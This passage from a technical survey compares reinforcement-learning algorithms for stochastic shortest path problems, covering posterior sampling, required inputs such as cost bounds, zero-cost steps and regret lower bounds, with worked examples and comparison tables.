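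The second rule matters later, when counts take a long time to double and the agent might otherwise keep a mediocre policy for thousands of episodes. If it were the only rule, the epochs would contain 1, 2, 3 episodes and so on, so 10,000 episodes would take about 141 epochs. With both rules, the number of epochs is at most about $\sqrt{2SAK\log T}$ plus $SA\log T$, where $T$ is the total number of steps.

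TSDE, an earlier algorithm for average-cost problems, used a similar rule that counted steps instead of episodes. In an SSP, that would allow about $\sqrt{T}$ epochs. Since $T$ can be far larger than $K$ when steps cost little, the resulting regret bound grows as $K^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$.

### Why a random model predicts the right cost on average

A sampled model may not be optimistic, so the proof in *Online Learning for Stochastic Shortest Path Model via Posterior Sampling*, the 2021 version of the paper, relies instead on the true and sampled models having the same distribution given the data. This holds if the true model is drawn from the prior, and it makes the optimal cost in the sampled model correct on average.

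Applying this over a whole epoch is harder because the number of episodes in an epoch depends on the model the agent drew, so a model that leads to quick success would get more weight. But the second rule caps that number at one more than in the previous epoch, and the agent knows this cap before it draws. The difference between the cap and the actual number then adds at most $B_\star$ to the regret per epoch. Changing plans mid-episode adds at most another $B_\star$ per epoch.

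Errors in the sampled transition probabilities contribute the most. The proof bounds them with variance-based confidence sets, as for Bernstein-SSP, although the algorithm itself never computes such a set. With positive costs, at least two states and two actions, and $K \ge S^2A$, the result is

$$R_K = O\!\left(B_\star S\sqrt{AK}\,L^2 + S^2A\sqrt{\frac{B_\star^3}{c_{\min}}}\,L^2\right), \qquad L = \log\frac{B_\star SAK}{c_{\min}}.$$

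Up to logarithmic factors, the leading term matches that of Bernstein-SSP and is $\sqrt S$ times the minimax lower bound. If some steps have zero cost, the designer can raise their costs slightly without changing the leading term.

### What the guarantee averages over

In this bound, $R_K$ is the Bayesian regret, which is averaged over the random transitions, the algorithm's draws and the prior. The theorems for the optimistic algorithms hold with high probability in every environment that meets their conditions, whereas a low Bayesian regret still allows high regret in an environment that is unlikely under the prior. For example, if the Bayesian regret is at most 100, an environment with a prior probability of 0.001 could have an expected regret of 100,000.

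If the average is finite, every episode ends with probability 1, except possibly in a set of environments with prior probability zero. The jammed door belongs to such a set under the uniform prior, because a continuous distribution gives no weight to a success probability of exactly 0. The theorem therefore does not cover this door, although the agent still gets through because draws that favour waiting become rarer.

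The theorem also requires every model in the prior to have an optimal cost of at most $B_\star$. PSRL-SSP does not take $B_\star$ as an input, so the designer has to build this limit into the prior. The Dirichlet distribution, the usual choice for tables of probabilities, does not satisfy it. Its parameters act like counts of imaginary past transitions, and the agent updates it by adding the real counts. No matter how much data the agent collects, a Dirichlet posterior with positive parameters gives some probability to models in which no action has more than a tiny chance of success, so the optimal cost across possible models has no upper limit.

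A good prior can greatly reduce exploration. If the designer expects waiting to succeed about 1% of the time, and encodes this as 1 imaginary success and 99 imaginary failures, the agent chooses to wait after its first draw with probability 0.14 instead of 0.98. But a prior that excludes the truth is dangerous. If every model in it lets the door open by itself with probability at least 0.03, as the faulty simulator did, the agent waits forever, however often it draws a new model.

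### Restoring optimism with several draws

*OPSRL-SSP*, from November 2026, combines sampling with optimism. Its aim is a high-probability guarantee for each environment without the extra factor of $\sqrt S$. At the start of each epoch, the algorithm does the following for every state and action:

1. It adds imaginary transitions to a pseudo-state with a fixed value of $-2B_\star$. In the plan, reaching this state ends the task and refunds twice the largest optimal cost. Real states receive no imaginary transitions, so a transition that the agent has never observed has probability 0 in every draw.
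2. It divides all the counts by an inflation factor $\kappa$. This leaves the average of the Dirichlet distribution unchanged but spreads out the draws, as if the agent had less data. At the door, with a failure probability of $\delta = 0.05$, $\kappa$ is about 71 after 1,000 uses of an action, so 1,000 observations carry the weight of 14.
3. It draws $J$ candidate lists of transition probabilities. $J$ grows with the logarithm of the number of steps so far. At the door it is 90 on the first step and 424 after a million.
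4. It runs value iteration, and in each update uses the candidate with the lowest expected remaining cost.

The agent follows the resulting policy until one of PSRL-SSP's two rules ends the epoch.

For the plan to be optimistic, each action needs at least one candidate that does not overestimate the expected value of $V^\star$ after the next step. Without inflation, the draws might cluster too tightly around a misleading average. The inflation factor spreads them widely enough that the true expected value lies within about one standard deviation of that average. A normally distributed variable exceeds its mean by more than one standard deviation with probability 0.159. The proof loses another factor of 2, so each draw is optimistic with probability at least $\gamma \approx 0.079$, however much data the agent has.

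All $J$ draws fail with probability at most $(1-\gamma)^J$. The algorithm chooses $J$ so that at step $t$ this is at most

$$\frac{\delta}{4\pi^2 SA\,t^2}.$$

The sum over all states, actions and steps is then at most $\delta/24$, even if an episode has no known length limit. A constant number of draws would not achieve this, because with unlimited time, all the candidates would fail at some step.

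Optimism at each step carries over to the whole plan. If each action has an optimistic candidate, one round of value iteration from $V^\star$ cannot raise any value, and neither can later rounds, so the final estimate is at most $V^\star$ everywhere. The rounds converge because every candidate has some chance of moving to the pseudo-state, much as EB-SSP's imaginary trips to the goal make its planning converge.

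EB-SSP's trips lead to a place with a remaining cost of 0, but the pseudo-state here needs a negative cost because the lower bound on the chance of an optimistic draw requires one outcome that is clearly better than all the others. Relative to a cost of $B_\star$, the real states save between 0 and $B_\star$, and the best outcome must save more than $2B_\star$. A pseudo-state with a cost of $-2B_\star$ meets this requirement by saving $3B_\star$, whereas a cost of 0 would save only $B_\star$.

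### The bound and a gap in its proof

The theorem in *OPSRL-SSP* states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_K = \tilde O\big(B_\star\sqrt{SAK} + B_\star S^2A\big).$$

It assumes the two conditions from 1991, known and strictly positive costs, and an upper bound $B_\star \ge 1$ that the designer must supply. The smallest cost enters only through logarithms. If some steps have zero cost, the designer has to raise their costs slightly and supply a bound that holds for the raised costs.

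However, the proof does not fully establish the leading term. It bounds the error of the observed frequencies by a quantity containing $S\log(e(1+n))$ after $n$ visits, but later treats this quantity as logarithmic in $S$. If the factor $S$ is kept, the leading term is again $B_\star S\sqrt{AK}$, the same order as for PSRL-SSP. The gap looks repairable, because the usual method bounds the error for the fixed function $V^\star$ separately, without the factor $S$. The paper states a suitable inequality but does not use it at this point. Even without the repair, the argument implies that the total cost is finite and therefore that every episode ends.

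The theoretical settings are also extremely cautious. At the door, $B_\star = 5$ and the pseudo-state has a value of $-10$. If the agent knows that trying costs 5, waiting looks better as long as more than 1 in 150 of its recorded transitions lead to the pseudo-state. After 1,000 real waits, the schedule has added more than 3,100 imaginary transitions. After about 2.1 million real waits, it has added at least 18,800, or roughly 1 for every 112 real waits. The agent therefore keeps waiting until the next doubling, for a total of at least 4.2 million waits and a cost of more than 400,000. PSRL-SSP with a uniform prior incurs a waiting cost of about 3.5 before its first try.

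### Beliefs about costs instead of transitions

A posterior can also describe the optimal costs directly. *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Ho, Singh and Guo, 2026) starts from a prior over $Q^\star(s,a)$, the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing optimally. The agent never observes $Q^\star$, but the Bellman equation relates it to the observed costs. Each new state-action pair therefore adds one equation that the unknown values of $Q^\star$ must satisfy.

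The method assumes that the agent can evaluate the average over next states in this equation after trying the action once. One try is enough in a deterministic environment, but in a random one the agent would need the transition probabilities or a good approximation of them. Learning these is the main difficulty in an SSP.

Ho and colleagues prove that, when costs are noise-free, the posterior lies on the set of solutions to the equations seen so far, and that every new pair reduces the dimension of this set by one. Such a thin set is hard to sample from numerically, so the method allows each equation an error of typical size $\epsilon$. Allowing this error makes sampling easier but can favour improper policies.

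In the door example, the equations are $Q(\text{wait}) = 0.1 + m$ and $Q(\text{try}) = 1 + 0.8m$, where $m$ is the smaller of the two values. The correct solution is 5.1 for waiting and 5 for trying. But if we set $Q(\text{wait})$ to any number below 5, such as $-1{,}000$, and $Q(\text{try})$ to $1 + 0.8\,Q(\text{wait})$, the second equation holds exactly and the first is off by only 0.1. These false solutions all fit the data equally well and recommend waiting.

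Ho and colleagues prove that this happens in every SSP with an improper policy. After the agent has tried everything, the total likelihood of the false solutions is still infinite, whereas for a proper policy it is finite. The false solutions' weight in the posterior depends on the prior and on $\epsilon$. At the door, each false solution is 0.61 times as likely as the correct one if $\epsilon = 0.1$, but only about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ times as likely if $\epsilon = 0.01$. A wide prior makes the problem worse because it includes more false solutions.

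The experiments use Deep Sea, a standard exploration test in which the agent descends a triangular grid by moving left or right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, but moving right every time earns a large reward at the end. The main comparison used a grid of depth 5 and averaged results over 10 runs of 100 episodes each. With exact sampling and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the agent soon settled on the best policy. With $\epsilon \ge 0.1$, it still chose worse policies after it had seen every action, and with $\epsilon \ge 0.5$ it failed, as did the other Bayesian methods in the comparison. It had lower regret than those methods at $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $0.1$, though one of them did better at $0.02$.

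Small values of $\epsilon$ make the computation harder. A tuned Monte Carlo sampler with 2,000 iterations per episode did not reliably identify the best policy at $\epsilon = 0.01$, although exact sampling worked at that setting. Exact sampling is feasible only for very small problems because it sums over a huge number of policies.

One variant of Deep Sea contains improper policies, and the agent still found the best policy after 36 episodes. The agent draws once per episode, and the program stops the episode when a state repeats. This rule is sound in a deterministic environment, where a fixed policy that revisits a state will loop forever. But it would also stop an agent at the door after one failed try. The paper gives no regret bound.

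### How the algorithms compare in practice

*Online Learning for Stochastic Shortest Path Model via Posterior Sampling* compares PSRL-SSP with UC-SSP, Bernstein-SSP, ULCVI and EB-SSP over 10,000 episodes, averaged over 10 runs. One environment, RandomMDP, has 8 states and 2 actions with random costs and transitions. The other, GridWorld, is a grid of 3 by 4 cells in which a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.85 and every step costs 1. PSRL-SSP had the lowest regret in both, by a wider margin on the grid. (The paper presents the results as curves, without final figures.)

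The prior was a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 0.1. The Bayesian theorem does not apply to these runs because both environments were fixed in advance, but the paper conjectures that the same bound holds for fixed environments.

*OPSRL-SSP* reports a larger comparison on one fixed RandomMDP and a 10-by-10 grid, with 500 runs of 5,000 episodes each. The new algorithm performed about as well as PSRL-SSP and EB-SSP and clearly better than a simple form of Q-learning. A grid search had tuned the other algorithms' settings for these environments. The paper then tested the algorithms on 20 new RandomMDPs, with 20 runs on each. The table shows each algorithm's average regret after 5,000 episodes, with 95% margins, and the leading term of its bound, omitting logarithms.

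| Algorithm | Approach | Leading term | Final regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC-SSP | optimism | $DS\sqrt{DAK/c_{\min}}$ | 144 ± 59 |
| PSRL-SSP | sampling | $B_\star S\sqrt{AK}$, averaged over the prior | 233 ± 65 |
| OPSRL-SSP | both | $B_\star\sqrt{SAK}$ | 252 ± 47 |
| Bernstein-SSP | optimism | $B_\star S\sqrt{AK}$ | 275 ± 62 |
| LCB-Advantage-SSP | optimism | $B_\star\sqrt{SAK}$ | 531 ± 176 |
| ULCVI | optimism | $B_\star\sqrt{SAK}$ | 940 ± 376 |
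| EB-SSP | optimism | $B_\star\sqrt{SAK}$ | 988 ± 123 |
| SVI-SSP | optimism | $B_\star\sqrt{SAK}$ | 2,152 ± 163 |

The order in the experiment is almost the reverse of the theoretical one, and the four algorithms at the bottom all have optimal leading terms. The experiment can hardly test the improvement from $S$ to $\sqrt S$, because with 8 states it is only a factor of 2.8, and differences in constants can easily outweigh that. The results for PSRL-SSP and OPSRL-SSP are too close to show which is better.

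PSRL-SSP came second with its default settings, which supports using posterior sampling in practice. The results don't show that sampling is better than optimism in general, because UC-SSP, an optimistic algorithm, came first, and the large differences among the optimistic algorithms depend partly on tuning.

OPSRL-SSP's result also comes from a simplified version of the algorithm that the theorem does not cover, with a single draw per action and a fixed, very small weight of 0.05 on the pseudo-state. Increasing the number of draws from 1 to 32 raised regret slightly, because choosing the best of many draws led to too much exploration. Regret was lowest with a pseudo-state weight of 0.05, and higher both at 0.1 and without a pseudo-state.

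Like the random environments, the grids have no improper policies. A move can slip in any direction, so even an agent that always pushes against a wall eventually reaches the goal. The same is true of the grid on which Tarbouriech and colleagues tested UC-SSP, where such a policy is very slow but not improper. The comparisons therefore measure how efficiently the algorithms learn, but not whether an agent abandons a policy that would never reach the goal. Among the tests in these papers, only the Deep Sea variant has such policies, and its transitions are deterministic.

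## What must the agent know before it starts?

OPSRL-SSP needs an upper bound on $B_\star$, and PSRL-SSP needs a prior consistent with such a bound. In a new environment, the designer may not know the inputs that describe what reaching the goal should cost ($B_\star$), how long it should take ($T_\star$), or whether every step has a positive cost ($c_{\min}$).

If the designer overestimates $B_\star$ or $T_\star$, the proofs still hold but learning is slower. An underestimate can leave the agent in an episode that never ends. For $c_{\min}$, an underestimate is safe but slows learning, while an overestimate invalidates the proofs.

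### When the guess for $B_\star$ is too low

The first algorithm of Cohen and colleagues from 2020 uses $B_\star$ to decide when an action counts as known, and it replans only at the goal or before an unknown action. Suppose the designer of the agent at the jammed door enters 0.1 for $B_\star$ instead of 5. An action then counts as known after about 18,400 uses instead of 95 million. The confidence sets are still wide, so waiting looks better than trying until the agent has waited about 35,000 times. Waiting becomes known before then, so the agent stops replanning and waits forever.

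Cohen and colleagues fix this with a method known as guess-and-double. The agent keeps a guess $\tilde B$, which starts at $c_{\min}$. If the guess were at least $B_\star$, the cost of interval $m$ would almost certainly stay below

$$24\,\tilde B\log\frac{4m}{\delta}.$$

When an interval reaches this limit, the agent concludes that its guess was too low, doubles it, and replans immediately, even in the middle of an episode.

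At the door, the limit is about 34 when waiting first becomes known, so the agent waits about 340 more times and then doubles its guess to 0.2. With the new guess, an action becomes known only after about 87,600 uses, so waiting is unknown again. The agent therefore replans after every wait and starts trying after about 35,000 waits, as it would have with the correct value.

With high probability, the guess never exceeds $2B_\star$, so it doubles at most six times in the door example. Each doubling can make known actions unknown again, but this adds only a logarithmic factor to the lower-order term of the regret bound. Bernstein-SSP doesn't need a guess, because its confidence ranges and replanning rule depend only on visit counts.

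### EB-SSP without $B_\star$

In EB-SSP, the input $B$ sets the size of the exploration bonus. If $B$ is below $B_\star$, the bonus may be too small to keep the plan optimistic, and the agent may abandon the better of two actions after unlucky outcomes. Value iteration may also fail to converge, since the convergence proof assumes that all predicted costs stay below $B$. The agent can't simply measure $B_\star$, because it is a maximum over all states and the agent may never visit some of them.

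Tarbouriech and colleagues therefore give a parameter-free version, which starts with $\tilde B = 1$ and raises the guess in three situations:

1. At the start of episode $k$, the agent raises $\tilde B$ to $\sqrt k/(S^{3/2}A^{1/2})$ if it is lower than that.
2. If the total cost since the last doubling exceeds a limit, the agent doubles $\tilde B$ immediately.
3. If a predicted cost exceeds $\tilde B$ during planning, the agent stops planning, doubles $\tilde B$ and starts planning again.

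The first rule alone would be enough if every episode ended, because it guarantees that the guess $\tilde B$ is at least $B_\star$ from episode $B_\star^2S^3A$ onwards. But while the guess is too low, the agent may follow an improper policy and never reach the goal, in which case the next episode never starts and the first rule never raises the guess.

The second rule gets the agent out of such an episode. The cost limit at step $t$ of episode $k$ is

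$$k\tilde B + 3x\Big(\tilde B\sqrt{SAk}\;\ell + \tilde B S^2A\,\ell^2\Big), \qquad \ell = \log_2\frac{2\tilde B\,tSA}{\delta},$$

where $x$ is a constant from the regret proof. In an endless episode $k$ stays fixed, so the limit grows only like $\log^2 t$. If every step costs at least $c_{\min}$, the total cost grows in proportion to $t$ and must eventually exceed the limit. At the door, with $\tilde B = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $x = 1$, this would happen after about 27,600 waits in a row. Once the guess is at least $B_\star$, the regret bound applies, and with high probability the agent never exceeds the limit again.

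The second rule can't replace the first, because an agent may incur slightly more than the optimal cost in every episode without reaching the limit. Suppose $B_\star = 10$, but the best policy costs only 1 from the initial state. With a guess of 4, the limit allows an average cost of at least 4 per episode. An agent that incurs a cost of 3 per episode has linear regret and never triggers a doubling.

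The third rule keeps planning finite. If the guess is large enough, the optimistic costs stay below $B_\star$ and hence below $\tilde B$. A predicted cost above $\tilde B$ is therefore evidence that the guess is too low, and the agent can act on that evidence without taking another step.

The growth rate in the first rule is as fast as the regret bound allows. The guess multiplies the lower-order term $S^2A$, and

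$$\frac{\sqrt k}{S^{3/2}A^{1/2}}\cdot S^2A = \sqrt{SAk},$$

which is no larger than the leading term. The agent can therefore let its guess rise far above $B_\star$ without changing the rate at which regret grows.

Not knowing $B_\star$ raises the lower-order term from $B_\star S^2A$ to $B_\star^3S^3A$. Until episode $B_\star^2S^3A$, the agent's guess of $B_\star$ may be too low, and the proof allows a cost of about $B_\star$ for each of those episodes. With $B_\star = 5$, 10 states and 4 actions, this period lasts 100,000 episodes, and the lower-order term rises from 2,000 to 500,000. By then the leading term $B_\star\sqrt{SAK}$ is only 10,000, and it takes about 250 million episodes to match the lower-order term. These figures omit constants and logarithms. The "parameter-free" algorithm also still needs tuning, since the paper requires only that $x$ be large enough, and an implementer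 would have to extract a value from the proof.

A low initial guess can help for a while. In the door example, $\tilde B = 1$ gives a smaller bonus than the correct value of 5, so the agent first tries the door after 16,384 waits instead of 131,072. But the guess keeps growing with the number of episodes, and the bonus grows with it, so waiting later appears to have no cost again.

### Estimating the cost from each state

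The method that cuts the task into pieces of $H$ steps sets the terminal cost to $8B_\star$. If each wait at the door costs 0.01 and the designer guesses that $B_\star$ is 0.25, the terminal cost is 2. In the agent's plan, waiting through a piece of 268 steps then costs $268 \times 0.01 + 2 = 4.68$. This is less than the cost of 5 for trying to get through, so the agent keeps waiting and never gets through.

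Cohen and colleagues avoid this in their 2021 paper by estimating the costs during learning. The agent first plays

$$L = 10^4\,T_\star^2S^2A\log^3\frac{KT_\star SA}{\delta}$$

episodes with Bernstein-SSP, which needs no value for $B_\star$. It multiplies the average cost per episode by 10. With high probability, the result is at least the optimal cost from the initial state and at most a constant times $B_\star$.

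The agent then starts using pieces, but its plans treat any state without an estimate as the goal. When it enters such a state, it ends the piece and runs a separate copy of Bernstein-SSP from there until it reaches the real goal. After $L$ visits to the state, the agent has an estimate for it too. A new phase then begins, in which the state counts as ordinary and the terminal cost is eight times the largest estimate so far. There are at most $S$ phases, and the agent keeps its data from earlier ones.

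Rosenberg and Mansour had used the same idea in the adversarial setting, with a cost of 1 per step, to estimate the SSP-diameter. Here it adds a term of order $T_\star^3S^3A$ to the regret. The leading term stays the same, but $L$ is very large. In the door example, with $\delta = 0.05$, $L$ exceeds the total number of episodes $K$ unless $K$ is above about 11.5 billion. In any shorter run, the agent would use only Bernstein-SSP and never cut the task into pieces. The procedure removes $B_\star$ from the inputs but still requires $T_\star$ to set $L$ and the length of a piece.

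### When $T_\star$ is too low

An underestimate of $T_\star$ makes the pieces too short. In the first section's example with slow and fast actions, this led the agent to choose the fast action too often and have linear regret. In some environments, the agent may not reach the goal at all.

Take a corridor that is 100 steps long, where each step forward costs 1 and waiting costs 0.1. The true $T_\star$ is 100. If the designer enters 1 and $K = 100$, a piece has about 53 steps, so no plan can reach the goal from the start within one piece. Every plan incurs the terminal cost, and the cheapest is to wait. The next piece begins in the same place, and an agent that has learned the corridor perfectly still waits forever. (An estimate of 2 would be enough here, because the logarithm in the formula for $H$ stretches the piece to 107 steps.)

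The guarantee that replaces $T_\star$ with a freely chosen value $x$ doesn't cover this case, because it holds only if some policy reaches the goal in at most $x$ expected steps. In the corridor, no such policy exists for $x$ below 100, the SSP-diameter.

If every step has a positive cost, the designer can use $B_\star/c_{\min}$ as a safe upper bound on $T_\star$. In the door example, this gives 50 instead of 5. This tenfold overestimate is serious for ULCVI because its lower-order term contains $T_\star^5$ and becomes 100,000 times larger.

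The other algorithms for fixed costs in this report mostly plan without a time limit or derive one from their data, so they don't take $T_\star$ as an input. But $T_\star$ becomes relevant again when some steps cost nothing.

### Steps that cost nothing

Zero-cost steps are harmless if the agent can't loop for free. For example, a courier may pay nothing on most streets but cross a toll bridge on every loop. Tarbouriech and colleagues formalise this by assuming that, with probability at least $q^\dagger$, every path that returns to its starting state costs at least $c^\dagger$. An agent that hasn't reached the goal after $S+1$ steps must have visited some state twice, so it keeps incurring costs. EB-SSP then works unchanged. The constants $q^\dagger$ and $c^\dagger$ appear only in logarithms, and the agent doesn't need to know them.

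If waiting at the door is free, this assumption fails. The usual remedy is to raise very small costs to some $\epsilon$, as in the second section. With this cost perturbation, the agent plans and learns as if each step cost

$$c_\epsilon(s,a) = \max\{c(s,a),\,\epsilon\}.$$

The algorithms for positive costs then apply.

The best policy takes at most $T_\star$ steps in expectation, so its cost rises by at most $\epsilon T_\star$ per episode. Let $C$ be the agent's real total cost and $R_K^\epsilon$ its regret under the raised costs. Raising costs never lowers a total, so

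$$C \;\le\; K\big(V^\star(s_{\text{init}}) + \epsilon T_\star\big) + R_K^\epsilon,$$

and therefore

$$R_K \;\le\; R_K^\epsilon + \epsilon T_\star K.$$

The last term accounts for the perturbation, which raises costs and can therefore change which policy looks best. Suppose one route consists of 40 zero-cost steps and another of a single step that costs 0.1. The first route is better, but with $\epsilon = 0.004$ it seems to cost 0.16, so the agent takes the second.

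A smaller $\epsilon$ reduces this term but increases $R_K^\epsilon$, because $\epsilon$ replaces $c_{\min}$ in the regret bound. So how small $\epsilon$ can be depends on the algorithm.

### From $K^{2/3}$ to a vanishing price

UC-SSP's regret bound has $1/c_{\min}$ under the square root next to $K$. Tarbouriech and colleagues handle zero costs in their 2020 paper by adding $k^{-1/3}$ to every cost in the first phase of episode $k$. A larger addition shrinks the $1/c_{\min}$ term but changes the costs more. Adding $k^{-1/3}$ balances these two effects, and regret grows like $K^{2/3}$. With $T_\star = 50$ and $K = 100{,}000$, the additions raise the best policy's total cost by about 160,000.

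In the bound for Bernstein-SSP, $c_{\min}$ appears only in the lower-order term, so Cohen and colleagues can use the much smaller $\epsilon = S^2A/K$. With 10 states, 4 actions and 100,000 episodes, this is 0.004. The added term is

$$\epsilon T_\star K = 0.004\cdot 50\cdot 100{,}000 = 20{,}000,$$

or 0.2 per episode. It doesn't grow with $K$, because $\epsilon K$ is always $S^2A = 400$. The regret as a whole grows like $\sqrt K$.

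However, the term that used to be lower order now also grows like $\sqrt K$. With $\epsilon$ in place of $c_{\min}$ it becomes $B_\star^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, which for $B_\star = 5$ is about 71,000, compared with 32,000 for the original leading term. An agent that knows $B_\star$ can remove the extra factor of $\sqrt{B_\star}$ by choosing $\epsilon = B_\star S^2A/K$, but the added term is then 100,000. This choice helps only if $K$ is much larger than $S^2AT_\star^2$, which is a million here. Bernstein-SSP does not need $B_\star$ or $T_\star$ to run, but the best way to tune it depends on both.

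With EB-SSP's choice of $\epsilon = 1/K^2$, the added term totals only 0.0005 in the example. An even smaller $\epsilon$ reduces it further but increases the constant in front of the leading term.

This choice requires the agent to know $K$ in advance. If it doesn't, it can plan for a block of 1 episode, then blocks of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and choose a new $\epsilon$ for each block. A block of $k$ episodes adds $T_\star/k$, so all the blocks together add at most $2T_\star$, or 100 here.

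A rough estimate $\bar T$ of $T_\star$ removes even this dependence. With $\epsilon = 1/(\bar TK)$, the added term is $T_\star/\bar T$. If $T_\star$ is 50, an estimate of 5 adds 10 to the total regret and an estimate of 2,500 adds 0.02. Tarbouriech and colleagues show that the bound depends on $T_\star$ only logarithmically if the estimate is at most a constant factor too low or polynomially too high. In the corridor, by contrast, an agent that used pieces of fixed length never reached the goal when the estimate was far too low.

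### Why perturbation does not rescue the explicit pieces

The method with explicit pieces can handle zero costs directly, but it needs $T_\star$ as an input. One might try to avoid this by raising all costs to $\epsilon$ and using $B_\star/\epsilon$ in place of $T_\star$.

The lower-order term rules this out because it contains $T_\star^5$, which becomes $(B_\star/\epsilon)^5$. The perturbation also adds a term proportional to $\epsilon K$. The sum of $\epsilon K$ and $1/\epsilon^5$ is smallest when $\epsilon$ is of order $K^{-1/6}$, and the regret then grows like $K^{5/6}$. (Tarbouriech and colleagues give $K^{4/5}$ because they start from a lower-order term with $T_\star^4$.) For 100,000 episodes, $K^{5/6}$ is about 14,700, while $\sqrt K$ is about 316.

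Cohen and colleagues suspect that this may be an inherent weakness of reducing SSPs to fixed-horizon problems, but the bound that Chen and colleagues proved for a variant of EB-SSP on the pieces suggests otherwise. That bound contains no power of $T_\star$, so replacing $T_\star$ with $B_\star/\epsilon$ should change only its logarithms.

A regret bound that allows zero-cost steps also does not guarantee that an agent can identify one good policy to keep. The next section shows that identifying one can be impossible when $c_{\min} = 0$.

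### The inputs side by side

All the algorithms in the table also need the states, the actions, the goal, the range of the costs and, except for PSRL-SSP, an accepted failure probability. Designers who raise zero costs usually choose $\epsilon$ based on $K$, so they must know $K$ or work in blocks that double in length. If the costs are known, the agent can read $c_{\min}$ from them.

| Algorithm | Inputs about the task | Regret with zero-cost steps |
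|---|---|---|
| UC-SSP | $c_{\min}$ | $K^{2/3}$ |
| Known and unknown pairs, with guess-and-double | $c_{\min}$ | $K^{2/3}$ |
| Bernstein-SSP | none | $\sqrt K$ |
| EB-SSP | $B_\star$ | $\sqrt K$ |
| Parameter-free EB-SSP | none | $\sqrt K$ |
| ULCVI on pieces | $B_\star$, $T_\star$, $K$ | $\sqrt K$ |
| ULCVI on pieces, with estimation by phases | $T_\star$, $K$ | $\sqrt K$ |
| LCB-Advantage-SSP | $B_\star$, $c_{\min}$ | $K^{4/5}$ |
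| SVI-SSP | $B_\star$, $c_{\min}$ | $\sqrt K$ |
| PSRL-SSP | a prior that limits the optimal cost to $B_\star$ | $\sqrt K$, averaged over the prior |
| OPSRL-SSP | $B_\star$ | $\sqrt K$ |

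## How much cost can no learner avoid?

An agent with every input in the table above still has to learn the transition probabilities by acting, and some of the actions it tries will be worse than the best one. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2020 that no learner can keep the resulting excess cost small on every problem. Suppose there are at least 2 states and 16 actions, $B_\star \ge 2$ and $K \ge SA$. Then for every learner there is an SSP, with a cost of 1 for each step, in which

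$$\mathbb{E}[R_K] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1024}\,B_\star\sqrt{SAK}.$$

(The theorem as printed describes a single problem that is hard for all learners. That cannot be right, since a learner that happened to favour the correct actions would do well on it. The proof supports the version given here.)

### One slightly better action in each state

In each state of the hard problem, one action reaches the goal with probability $1/B_\star$, and every other action reaches it with probability $(1-\Delta)/B_\star$ for some small $\Delta$. If the action fails, the agent stays where it is and can try again, so the problem has no traps. Each episode starts in a random state, and what the agent learns in one state doesn't help it choose actions in the others.

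A wrong action lowers the chance of finishing by $\Delta/B_\star$. An agent that doesn't finish still incurs an expected cost of $B_\star$ even if it acts optimally from then on, so each wrong action adds $\Delta$ to the expected regret. The next step is to count the wrong actions.

With 10 states, 16 actions, $B_\star = 5$ and 100,000 episodes, an informed agent needs about 500,000 steps, or 50,000 per state. If $\Delta = 0.04$, the best action succeeds with probability 0.2 and the others with probability 0.192. After $n$ uses of an action, the random error in its observed success rate is about $\sqrt{1/(B_\star n)}$. This error falls to 0.008, the gap between the two probabilities, after $B_\star/\Delta^2 = 3{,}125$ uses. Testing all 16 actions that often takes 50,000 steps per state, which is the entire run. Most of those steps use wrong actions, so the regret is close to $0.04 \cdot 500{,}000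 = 20{,}000$.

The agent's regret is largest when the gap is 0.04. If the gap were twice as large, the agent would find the best action in a quarter of the time, and its regret would be about 10,000. If the gap were half as large, the agent would never find the best action, but its mistakes would also add up to only 10,000. In general, the worst gap is $\Delta = \sqrt{SA/K}$, which gives regret of order $\Delta K B_\star = B_\star\sqrt{SAK}$.

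To make this rigorous, Cohen and colleagues compare the problem with one in which all actions are equally bad. If the gap is small, the data from the two problems look so similar that the agent behaves almost the same way in both. Because $K$ episodes can take any number of steps, they count only the first $2KB_\star$ steps and show that the regret is already large by then. Their proof uses a gap 64 times smaller than the one above, so in this example the theorem guarantees a regret of only about 20, compared with the rough estimate of 20,000.

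Every policy in this problem is proper, so the unavoidable cost comes from telling nearly equal actions apart rather than from policies that never reach the goal.

### When the whole task costs less than 1

If each step costs 1, $B_\star$ cannot be below 1. For smaller values, Cohen and colleagues used a different problem in 2021. Every action now leads straight to the goal, and the uncertainty is in the costs, which are random and unknown. The best action costs 1 with probability $B_\star$ and otherwise nothing, while the others cost 1 with probability $B_\star + \Delta$. For $B_\star \le 1/2$, at least 2 states and 2 actions, and $K \ge B_\star SA$, the expected regret is at least

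$$\frac{1}{32}\sqrt{B_\star SAK}.$$

The rate changes because the cost of an episode varies by different amounts in the two problems. In the first, the number of steps to the goal has a standard deviation of about $B_\star$. In the second, the cost is either 0 or 1 with mean $B_\star$, so its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{B_\star}$. For $B_\star = 0.01$, the standard deviation is about 0.1, ten times the mean, so the agent needs more data than the old formula gives. ULCVI's leading term, $\sqrt{(B_\star^2+B_\star)SAK}$, matches both lower bounds up to logarithmic factors.

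Bernstein-SSP's leading term, $B_\star S\sqrt{AK}$, is smaller than the lower bound $\sqrt{B_\star SAK}$ when $B_\star$ is below $1/S$. The two results are consistent because Bernstein-SSP assumes that the agent knows the costs.

### Upper and lower bounds side by side

The table gives regret bounds, omitting constants and logarithmic factors, for positive costs between 0 and 1 and $B_\star \ge 1$. The third column gives the factor by which the leading term exceeds $B_\star\sqrt{SAK}$.

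| Algorithm | Leading term | Excess factor | Lower-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC-SSP | $DS\sqrt{DAK/c_{\min}}$ | $\frac{D}{B_\star}\sqrt{SD/c_{\min}}$ | $S^2AD^2$ |
| Bernstein-SSP | $B_\star S\sqrt{AK}$ | $\sqrt S$ | $B_\star^{3/2}S^2A/\sqrt{c_{\min}}$ |
| ULCVI | $B_\star\sqrt{SAK}$ | 1 | $T_\star^5B_\star^{-2}S^2A$ |
| EB-SSP | $B_\star\sqrt{SAK}$ | 1 | $B_\star S^2A$ |
| SVI-SSP | $B_\star\sqrt{SAK}$ | 1 | $B_\star S^2A$ |
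| PSRL-SSP (averaged over the prior) | $B_\star S\sqrt{AK}$ | $\sqrt S$ | $B_\star^{3/2}S^2A/\sqrt{c_{\min}}$ |
| OPSRL-SSP (as stated) | $B_\star\sqrt{SAK}$ | 1 | $B_\star S^2A$ |

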